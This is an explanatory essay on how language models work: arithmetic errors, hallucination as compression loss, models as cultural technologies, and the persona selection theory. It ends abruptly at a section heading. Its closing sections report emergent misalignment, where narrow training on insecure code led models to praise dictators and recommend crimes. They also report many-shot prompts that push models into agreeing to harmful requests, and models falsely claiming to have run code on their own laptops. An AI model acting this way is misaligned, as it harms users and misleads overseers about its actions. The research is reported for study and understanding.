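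In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. This rounds down to a carry of 1, and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6. A little noise in the estimate would not change the carry. In 145 + 132 + 121, however, the potential is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, so the correct carry is 0. An overestimate of 0.02 would make the carry 1 and change the answer from 398 to 498.

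The voltages in a calculator also vary continuously, but engineers design the circuits to keep them well away from the boundary between a 0 and a 1. The network has no such margin. Its errors have a pattern, as rounding errors do, but they are not limited to the last digit, because a wrong carry can change the first.

### Whether the procedure extends to longer numbers

A calculator's rule works for every number that fits on the display, and most calculators show an error message when a number doesn't fit. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) tested whether small language models still add correctly when the numbers are longer than any they trained on. One model, Lucie-7B, was trained on numbers of up to 30 digits and got 98.6% of sums right within that range. It got 13.6% right when the numbers were one or two digits longer and 2.3% when they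 were three or four digits longer, and it gave no warning that they were outside the range.

They connect this result with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. No finite list of answers settles which rule she was following. The puzzle applies to people too, so it can't show on its own that models are worse at following rules. The sudden drop in accuracy is better evidence, because engineers can design a calculator to do the same thing in every column, and these models evidently had not learned to do that.

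When Barman and colleagues gave another small model markers showing which digits belonged in the same column, its accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training rose from zero to 34.2%. They also gave Qwen3-32B, a larger model, an exact procedure for adding digit by digit and asked it to write out every step. It still got only 39% of sums right with 35-digit numbers, compared with 90% with five-digit numbers. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps, so even a right answer was poor evidence that the model had followed the procedure.

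### Multiplication and arithmetic load

Multiplication is harder because it involves many partial products as well as carries. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, generated 10,000 problems and presented each one as text, as an image and, where possible, as speech. They measured difficulty by arithmetic load, the total number of digits in the two factors multiplied by the number of nonzero digits. The load is 4 × 4 = 16 for 47 × 36, 5 × 2 = 10 for 300 × 20, and 10 × 10 = 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros.

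Accuracy fell sharply as load increased and was often near zero at loads above 100. The table shows the load at which each model's fitted accuracy falls to 50%, for typed numerals and for images of numbers spelled out in words.

| Model | Typed numerals | Number words in an image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 61 |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 51 |
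| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 74 |

Accuracy can fall steeply as the numbers get longer. For typed numerals, GPT-5.4's fitted curve gives an accuracy above 99% for multiplying two three-digit numbers without zeros, about 68% for two four-digit numbers and less than 1% for two five-digit numbers. Someone who tried it on a few three-digit products would not learn how soon it fails.

In separate checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every format, so misreading the problems does not explain their failures. A pocket calculator's wrong answers, by contrast, usually come from input errors.

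Training a model on a standard method does not easily fix the problem. Balter and colleagues trained the two Qwen models further on about a thousand worked examples of each of three methods, including school long multiplication. In 432 comparisons with the smaller model, the training turned one wrong answer into a right one and 113 right answers into wrong ones. With the larger model, the figures were 4 and 117. Extra training on the format of worked solutions, without any particular method, also did much more harm than good. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* reports that small networks of two to twelve layers, trained from scratch in the standard way, stayed below 1% accuracy on four-digit multiplication.

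### How small errors add up

Balter and colleagues give a simple model of why long calculations fail. If a calculation takes N steps, and each step fails independently with probability p, then

P(correct) = (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.01, each step is 99% reliable. The chance of a correct result is then 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%, for 16 steps, and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, for 100 steps. To be right 99% of the time over 100 steps, a system can fail on no more than about one step in 10,000.

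The formula explains why a system that seems excellent at small sums can be useless for large ones, but it doesn't fit the measurements well. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the load, an error rate that gives 68% accuracy at a load of 64 would give about 54% at a load of 100, but GPT-5.4's fitted curve is below 1% there. Either each step becomes less reliable in longer problems, or the failures are not independent. The formula also assumes that nothing corrects a mistake along the way.

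### With and without written working

A model can store intermediate results and correct mistakes by writing out its working, because each step becomes part of the context for the next. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of how these models operate, describes a model that got two out of three products wrong without guidance, giving 26,911 for 299 × 89 instead of 26,611. It got all three right when the prompt included a step-by-step method and a worked example.

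The wrong answer is hard to spot because it is only 1.1% too high. A careful user might estimate 300 × 90 = 27,000, which is closer to the wrong answer than to the right one. Such near misses are common in at least one small model. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications each, and Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the right one were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% by chance. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this pattern, and the carry-potential account of addition errors didn't fit Qwen3.5-2B's multiplication. A user therefore can't rely on one rule about how language models go wrong for all of them.

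Newer models get much further. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Balter and colleagues also tested, made no mistakes up to a load of 100. It used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models and took over an hour on each format, while the others took minutes. In a further test, it began to make mistakes at a load of about 360, which corresponds to multiplying two ten-digit numbers with one zero in each.

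Mental arithmetic is more limited. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) measures a model's "zero-error horizon", the largest size up to which it makes no errors. GPT-5.2's horizon for multiplication was 126, and the paper advises caution with three-digit numbers. There are only about 16,000 pairs of numbers up to 126, so a tester can try them all instead of relying on a random sample.

The most recent results are better still, though less systematic. *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, an informal test of many models on seven products, found that average accuracy fell from 96% on 12 × 12 to zero on a product of two nine-digit numbers. In the June 2026 update, *LLM Mental Math*, three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, got all seven products right five times each. The test is small, and its hardest product, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, uses such a neat pair of numbers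 that the answer may well appear in training text. Even so, it is no longer accurate to say that the best models can't do sums. Unlike calculators, though, they still have no stated limit and give no error message when someone goes beyond it.

### Why the same question can get different answers

Baio objects that an AI system's answers aren't repeatable. One main reason they vary is sampling, which produced the different opening years for the Sydney Harbour Bridge. But the answers may still vary a little even if the program always takes the most probable token.

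The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each sum is rounded back to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI companies' servers process many users' requests in batches, and the software may group its additions differently when the batch size changes. The effect is tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher, and all the text that follows depends on that token. A person's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment.

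Engineers can make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch, though this usually makes it slower. This would answer Baio, but it would not make the model as dependable as a calculator. Bolton and colleagues always took the most probable token, and Qwen3.5-2B still got 44% of its multiplications wrong. If a model gives the same answer three times, its output is stable but may still be wrong. Two different answers to a sum are more informative, since at least one must be wrong.

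### Running code and checking proofs

A deployed system can also pass the calculation to another program, much as GeneGPT passed its questions to a database. If a user asks for 299 × 89, the model writes a line of code, an interpreter runs it and returns 26,611, and the model copies the number into its reply. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial systems often use such tools for larger calculations. When a system does this, the user has the same reason to believe the answer as with any calculator, which is a theoretically mediated instrument in Duede's sense. How the model came to write the code no longer matters. The user does need to know that the code ran, because a reply can mention a calculation that never took place.

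The user also has to trust that the code solves the right problem. In the CSIRO quiz question, an interpreter would correctly calculate 1994 − 1942 as 52, but the grandmother was still 51 until her birthday that year. The interpreter can't detect that the answer also depends on whether her birthday had passed.

A proof can settle infinitely many cases, while running code usually settles one at a time. A proof checker verifies proofs mechanically, much as an interpreter computes sums. It takes a theorem and proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms and earlier results. It doesn't matter where the steps came from. A model that fails in 99 attempts out of 100 can still supply a sound proof, because the checker rejects the failures.

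The checker cannot detect whether the formal statement matches what people meant, so somebody has to compare the two. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If a formal version left out the word "positive", it would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the checker would reject any attempted proof.

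A slip that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. If the author required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would meet the condition, and the checker would accept a proof that established nothing. Fermat's theorem fits on one line, so a mathematician can quickly rule out such slips. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, is harder to check. It depends on definitions of several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, and a mistake in any of them could change what the proof establishes. People also have to trust the checker and any axioms the proof assumes, though the same checker has usually processed many other proofs.

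Most questions people ask a chatbot have no formal statement, so no checker can confirm that the answers are right. For example, none can confirm that a summary keeps the important points of a report. Even when a system uses a calculator, the calculation supports only part of the answer. If a reply gives Seville's average July high to one decimal place, a code interpreter may have correctly averaged thirty-one temperatures that the model recalled wrongly.

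## Is it an information processor, and what information does it hold?

People who call a chatbot an information processor usually mean that it holds or fetches information. To average thirty-one temperatures from Seville, a calculator needs only the numbers a user enters, but a chatbot that supplies the temperatures itself has to hold them or look them up. The phrase also has a much broader meaning.

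In the broad sense, an information processor is anything that transforms signals by rule. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, preferred the name "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence". In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) retells Simon's story of how they first ran the Logic Theorist, a program that proves theorems in logic. Their computer had not arrived, so one January evening they gave index cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each card held one of the program's subroutines or part of its memory. The group proved the theorems by carrying out the instructions on their cards whenever the program called for them.

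A chatbot, a payroll program and the Simon family with their cards are all information processors in this sense. A program that prints temperatures at random is one too, so calling a system an information processor is no reason to believe its answers.

In the narrower sense, an information processor preserves content about the world and returns it on request, as a library catalogue or a photocopier does. Whether to believe its output depends on what went in and how much of it was preserved. The statistician Shalizi has this sense in mind when he calls language models a new form of information retrieval.

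### Prediction as compression

Engineers can use a base model's next-token probabilities to compress text, by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. An item with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, where a bit is one binary digit. An item with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, because three binary digits can distinguish eight possibilities, and an item with probability 1/1024 takes 10. In the earlier example of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the correct year had a probability of 60%, so it takes about 0.7 bits, while 1933, at 10%, takes about 3.3.

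The penalty that training reduces is the same logarithm in different units, so a model that predicts its training text better also compresses it better. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training as building a two-part code. One part is the model, and the other records whatever the model fails to predict. A computer could rebuild the training text exactly from both parts, but a chatbot has only the model, so it lacks whatever the model did not learn.

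### Why common patterns survive and rare facts do not

The founding year of a little-known school could be almost any year since 1500. Li (2026) estimates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that such a fact contains about 9 bits of information, since there are roughly 500 candidates. A model that stores the year saves those 9 bits each time the training text mentions it, which may be only once. A grammatical pattern that saves a tenth of a bit in each of a billion sentences saves 100 million bits in total. When space is limited, training reduces the penalty most by learning the grammar first.

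A model has limited space for information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models on random data, which contain no patterns, and estimated that a model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes. General patterns use up some of this. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) states that the capacity left for arbitrary facts is at most the total minus what the patterns take.

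Pan and colleagues tested this on artificial data about invented individuals, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Small models learned facts only about the most frequent individuals, while larger models also learned facts about less frequent ones. Each small model gave false answers about individuals whose frequency fell below a certain threshold, even if they had appeared many times in its training data.

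Li found a similar relationship in real models, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 models of known size, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably give both the field of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and something real connected with that person's work. Newer models were no better at such questions than older ones of the same size, although developers have been fitting more reasoning ability into small models. Li's explanation is that better training can compress a skill because it is a general procedure, but nobody can work out a founding year from other facts.

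### The blurry JPEG

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), popularised the comparison between language models and JPEGs, image files that save space by discarding detail. His best example is a photocopier at a German construction company. In 2013, workers there copied a floor plan showing three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three rooms were labelled 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored one image for labels that looked alike and printed it three times.

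The workers would have distrusted a smudged copy, but the wrong numbers were sharp. Chiang argues that a chatbot's false statements are compression errors of the same kind. The model fills a gap with something that resembles the surrounding material, and because its output is grammatical, the invented part reads as well as the rest. A reader can find the error only by checking the answer against the original or other knowledge of the world.

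*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, objects that a language model performs a different kind of compression. The post treats everything people have written as one random example of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and sampling puts some back. This account is closer to how models work, since a reply is a new sample from a distribution and has no single original behind it. It also explains why some variation is harmless, such as a new wording of a familiar explanation, while changing a founding year makes the reply wrong.

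Chiang also saw that compression can produce more than copies. The best way to compress a million worked sums is to discover the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which can also do sums that were never in the file. He thought GPT-3 had not discovered these rules, because its accuracy at adding and subtracting fell to 10% with five-digit numbers. Later models do far better at arithmetic.

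Chiang said his analogy would no longer hold if models could produce text good enough to train new models. Developers now often train models on text that older models wrote, but they usually select it first, for example by keeping only solutions that pass a check. This shows that some of the output is good enough, which is less than Chiang asked for.

### Large models as cultural and social technologies

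*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, *Science*, 2025) compares language models with older technologies and institutions. Writing, print and libraries let people use what others have learned, and markets and bureaucracies also summarise and reorganise it. A price, for example, lets a buyer act without knowing how a product was made. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training text, and with the workers who rated the model's replies.

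Leaving things out makes such summaries useful, but it can also do harm. Before 2008, central banks followed a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

In *AI as Social Technology*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) develop this idea using the concept of a coarse-graining, a simplified representation that keeps the main features of something complex and drops the rest. They give the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed just enough good grain into poorer grain to reach a higher grade, and the farmers who had sold them the good grain lost out. The grades were useful on average, but the detail they dropped mattered more to some people than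 to others.

A language model is a coarse-graining of its training text, and nobody chose its categories. A farmer could read the definition of a grade, but people often cannot tell which distinctions a language model ignores, so they cannot correct for the loss. Farrell and Shalizi add that training a statistical model to perform well on average means accepting worse performance in rare situations, and that the model's output may not show that a situation is rare.

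Farrell and Shalizi write mainly for institutions, not for someone with a single question, but their view implies that people should rely on these models most for matters that are common in the training text and least for unusual or new ones. For instance, the US armed services use different terms for similar things, and Farrell and Shalizi expect models to be very good at translating between those terms. They also warn that some differences in wording reflect real differences in how the services operate, which a smooth translation would hide.

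Summaries of public comments carry a greater risk. The political scientist Daniel Berliner, whom Farrell and Shalizi quote, argues that models are good at grouping comments into broad themes but poor at spotting a comment that raises a problem nobody had thought of. Finding such comments may be the main reason for consulting the public. An official who wants to know what most people said could reasonably use a model's summary, but one looking for unexpected problems should have someone read the comments.

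People's reliance on earlier technologies also depended on the institutions around them. Readers of print, for example, came to rely on editors, peer review and libel law. Farrell and colleagues think people will have to build comparable institutions around large models.

### Why models state falsehoods

A language model nearly always returns an answer, whereas a library catalogue returns nothing if the library has no book on the subject. Shalizi explains this by smoothing, the statistical practice of treating similar cases as if they were alike. Smoothing lets a model respond sensibly to a question that never appeared in its training text by drawing on questions that did. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how a model that lacks the necessary fact produces details by analogy with more common patterns. The same process therefore produces both good answers to new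 questions and hallucinations.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical argument that base models must make some errors of this kind. As an opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Suppose a training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. If so many people appear only once, there must be many more who don't appear at all. A method devised by Alan Turing estimates that about 200 of the next 1,000 mentions, or 20%, would be of someone new. The model has no information about those people's birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If it gives birthdays as readily as its training text does, it will be wrong at least about 20% of the time.

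For birthdays, the exact result is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

which holds with a probability of at least 99%. Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, N is the number of examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the actual frequencies. If s is 20% and N is a billion, the two middle terms together subtract about one percentage point. A base model with δ = 0 would then be wrong at least 19% of the time.

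The floor applies only to arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. In an earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for a base model to make errors about facts that appear more than once, such as references to books and articles, or about systematic facts such as sums. Consistent with this, Vladimir Gubailovsky reports in the Russian site TechInsider that a Stanford University study found the newest models almost never invented references, once one of language models' best-known faults.

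The floor also does not apply to every system. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator, and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Post-training could move a language model closer to this, but they argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for declining.

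"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each test should state how confident a model must be before it answers, and should set the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and declining to answer scores zero. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then loses six points on average (0.3 − 0.7 × 9), and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. This would remove the reward for guessing below the threshold, but it would not by itself enable a model to detect when it is likely to be wrong.

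### The known-entity circuit

At least one model has a mechanism that partly does this. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found a circuit that is on by default and makes the model say it lacks the information to answer. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature that represents known entities suppresses this circuit and the model answers. The circuit stays on for the unknown name "Michael Batkin", so the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the known-entity feature during a question about Batkin, the model fairly consistently said that he plays chess.

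The feature can also misfire without any interference, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Compression makes this likely, because a person's name appears in every article about them while any particular fact appears in only a few. Li describes a similar failure in GPT-4o. In 2024 it correctly identified Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university, but invented the names of its challenges. Li did not look inside the model, so nobody knows whether the same mechanism caused it.

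Farrell and colleagues argue that models hallucinate because they have no conception of truth and falsity. Anthropic's finding makes that explanation look too simple. The feature responds to whether a name is familiar, and this affects whether the model answers at all, even though the feature does not track whether a statement is true. A refusal is therefore some evidence that the model doesn't recognise the name, and the riskiest questions may be about people and events that are just well known enough for the model to recognise.

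### Current hallucination rates

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of difficult factual questions called AA-Omniscience. In its late 2026 results, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The hallucination rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't get right.

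A low rate is therefore easy to misread. Earlier in the year, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 1%. A model that small holds few facts, so it can score well on this measure only by declining most of the questions it cannot answer correctly. The table compares two invented models on 1,000 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
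| Right answers | 600 | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 9 |
| Declined | 360 | 891 |
| Hallucination rate | 10% | 1% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 6% | 8% |

Model B's hallucination rate is a tenth of Model A's, but an answer from Model B is slightly more likely to be wrong. Neither percentage would apply directly to everyday questions, which are mostly about more familiar things.

### What search changes

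A product that searches the web or a database does not depend on its weights for every fact. Searching helps most with rare facts, which compression tends to lose. When the product copies a figure from an official record, the user's main reason to believe the figure is the record, and a link lets the user check it.

An answer based on a search can still be wrong. The source may be wrong, or it may be about something else, such as the weather at an airport twenty kilometres away. The search may also find nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues note that tests still reward a guess in that case, so a model may answer from its weights as confidently as if it had found a source. A user who sees links under the answer could easily assume that they support every sentence.

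Even when a correct account has been published, a chatbot may not give it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about faked content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles about the claims. The models may not have found those articles, or may have given more weight to other material.

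Models also make mistakes about text in their input, as Bing and Bard did in Willison's examples when they added material to their search results. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "two" or "three". One likely cause is that the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

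Finally, a question may be ambiguous. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobiles may accurately report an excellent source and still not help them.

### Results that were in no source

An information processor in the narrow sense returns what people put into it, perhaps rearranged. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Andreas Maier reports that in November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of something nobody had known. The proof concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the best possible value to be 2. The proof shows that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors,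 that means about 5.6 million operations instead of a billion.

OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since independently proved that it works. The November paper added the proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in Lean. A system that could only summarise the opinions in its training text would have given the exponent as 2.

People who regard large models as cultural technologies can reply that such technologies have always produced things that none of their users knew, such as a market price that no trader could have calculated. Shalizi wrote in 2025 that markets and scientific disciplines achieve feats beyond any individual mind, and that he had no idea what large models might make possible. Farrell and colleagues suggested using the models as maps to explore uncharted territory and find connections between scattered pieces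 of knowledge. A proof that combines techniques many mathematicians developed over decades would be an example. A new proof also doesn't show that an agent produced it, since the Simon family proved theorems by following index cards.

Compression supports this reply. Methods of proof recur in thousands of papers, so compression preserves them even when it loses a founding year. They also apply to problems that no paper has solved, just as Chiang's calculator does sums that were not in the file. Anthropic observed a small example of this inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first represented the fact that Dallas is in Texas, then combined it with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

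The reply works, but its defenders must give up some of what they said. Shalizi also wrote in 2025 that these models are not reasoning systems, and it is hard to see what that could now mean to a mathematician who relies on the proof. Farrell and colleagues expected models to be least accurate in entirely new situations. They could respond that they meant typical, unchecked answers, and that a system can solve a famous problem and still fail at most new ones. They may be right, since one success doesn't show how often a system fails.

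Their warning about novelty still holds for answers that nobody can check, but they treat two kinds of unfamiliar question alike. The exponent of matrix multiplication follows from definitions found in many textbooks, so a system with enough skill and computing power can work it out. The founding year of a little-known school can't be derived from other facts, so a model that has not retained it can only look it up, decline to answer or guess.

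## Is it a simulator?

People who call a language model a simulator mean that it continues a text as some speaker might, adding a token at each step. The model has no stated equations for its subject. Scientists who simulate a double pendulum, by contrast, start with equations they can state, and each step of their program represents a moment in the pendulum's swing.

A base model given the opening of a holiday postcard from Seville in July is likely to continue that it was 50 degrees in the shade. If the text opens like a table from the weather service instead, the model is likely to give an average high of about 36 °C. Both are good predictions of what such a writer would put, but only the second is an accurate report of the weather. The equations, data and program that give people reason to believe a weather simulation therefore don't support a language model's sentence about the weather.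 People could still validate a model as a simulator of speakers by comparing its output with what real speakers say, as researchers do when they try models in place of survey respondents.

### Simulators and role play

Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a model trained to predict text comes to represent the agents who produce the text, including their beliefs and aims. "Simulators", an essay published the same year under the name janus, distinguishes the model from the characters it can produce. Murray Shanahan and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots in 2023. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), Shanahan's group holds that role play explains a chatbot's behaviour better than attributing mental states to it does.

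*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of a base model continuing a story. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been trying to get the same job for months. The model continues with David giving her a lukewarm reference. To predict that, it needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

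Researchers call such characters personas, often without defining the word. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics, such as values, traits and style, that persist across everything one speaker writes. A woman who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because her values stay the same and her manner changes predictably with the occasion.

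### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic turned these ideas into an explicit theory, though they don't claim it is original. Pre-training, the stage of next-token prediction that yields a base model, teaches a model to produce many characters, including real people, fictional people and the AI systems in films and novels. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, who answers in chat products. On this theory, the way to predict what a chatbot will do is to ask what the Assistant would do.

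They describe post-training as conditioning, in the sense that word has in probability theory. At the start, the model gives some weight to many different ideas of who the Assistant is. A training example pairs a request x with a response y, and it changes the weight of each possible character c according to how likely that character was to respond in that way:

new weight of c ∝ old weight of c × P(y | x, c).

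The table applies this rule to three characters, using invented figures. In each training example, a user asks for ordinary code and the response contains a security hole the user didn't ask for.

| Character | Weight at the start | Chance of adding the hole | Weight after one example | Weight after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| Sloppy | 9% | 20% | 56% | 37% |
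| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 16% | 63% |

Training never narrows the model to a single character, so the conversation can still change which character it plays. This would explain why a prompt containing many examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests can make it agree to the next one, since the examples are evidence about which character is speaking.

The theory is compatible with models learning new abilities in post-training, such as the exact format for calling another program. Under the theory, these are things the Assistant now knows how to do. A model may also play the Assistant badly or stop playing it. For example, some chatbots eventually produce text that resembles their training data when asked to repeat a word such as "company" over and over.

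### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about other things. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

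The conditioning rule explains both results. Training on security holes that the user didn't request raises the weight of malicious characters, who also tend to say malicious things about politics or marriage. When the user asks for insecure code, a careful assistant will write it about as readily as a malicious one, so the weight of each character hardly changes. Developers now use this effect in inoculation prompting, where they reword training requests so that an unwanted response counts as following instructions.

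One objection to this explanation is that it could also have accounted for the trained model staying polite, since most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm. The arithmetic answers part of this objection. Suppose the sloppy and malicious characters are each 50% likely to add the hole. The careful character's share still shrinks toward zero as examples accumulate, which leaves the other two in their original ratio of nine to one, so the malicious share rises from 1% to 10%. The theory therefore predicts more malice than before, even if carelessness is far more common, but it can't predict how much more without measurements of the real weights.

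A stranger result fits the theory better. Betley's group trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. For instance, it said that the United States had 38 states. The bird names and the number of states have little in common except that a person living at that time might mention both.

Nadaf looked for the mechanism in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized model. The model read the same response twice, once after instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after instructions describing the speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences in four unrelated fields overlapped about 650 times more than expected by chance. When Nadaf removed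 this shared pattern from the activations throughout harmful training, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared pattern to the model without the harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

That is good evidence that the pattern matters, but the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have prevented learning altogether, not just generalisation. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast that best supports the persona explanation. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for models trained on the same code framed as educational. The expected difference did appear in the first step of training, but it was small, and a first step on harmless chat pushed the model even further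 towards misaligned answers.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. After such training, models that answered questionnaires in character more often chose extreme ratings and contradicted their earlier answers. If the training only selected a worse character, it would not obviously make the model play all the other characters more crudely.

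### Characters inside the network

Marks and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Strengthening one of these vectors makes the model show the trait. Instructions, examples in the prompt and further training all move the model along the same directions, as one would expect if training and prompting both work by changing which character is speaking.

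*The Assistant Axis* (2026) compares the Assistant with other characters a model can play. The researchers told models to play many different roles, recorded the average activations for each role, and calculated how the default Assistant's activations differed from the rest. This difference, called the Assistant axis, lines up closely with the direction along which the characters vary most. Marks and colleagues report that the axis already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. They also report that pushing a post-trained model's activations away from the Assistant end can make the model stop identifying as an AI.

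Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers can read emotional content from the activations of base models as accurately as from those of post-trained ones. But *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that some post-trained models can recognise text they generated earlier, while base models cannot. Post-training therefore seems to give the Assistant something that other characters lack.

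The Assistant's human origins also show in what chatbots say about themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When Claude explained how it had added numbers, it described carrying the 1, as a person would, but it had actually added along two parallel paths.

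Most articles about sugar say "our ancestors", so a program that copied common phrases would say it too, without simulating a character. The blazer is stronger evidence of a character, because it suits a shopkeeper and has nothing to do with the task. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account for general readers, goes further and says that the company would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

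### When the character makes odd mistakes

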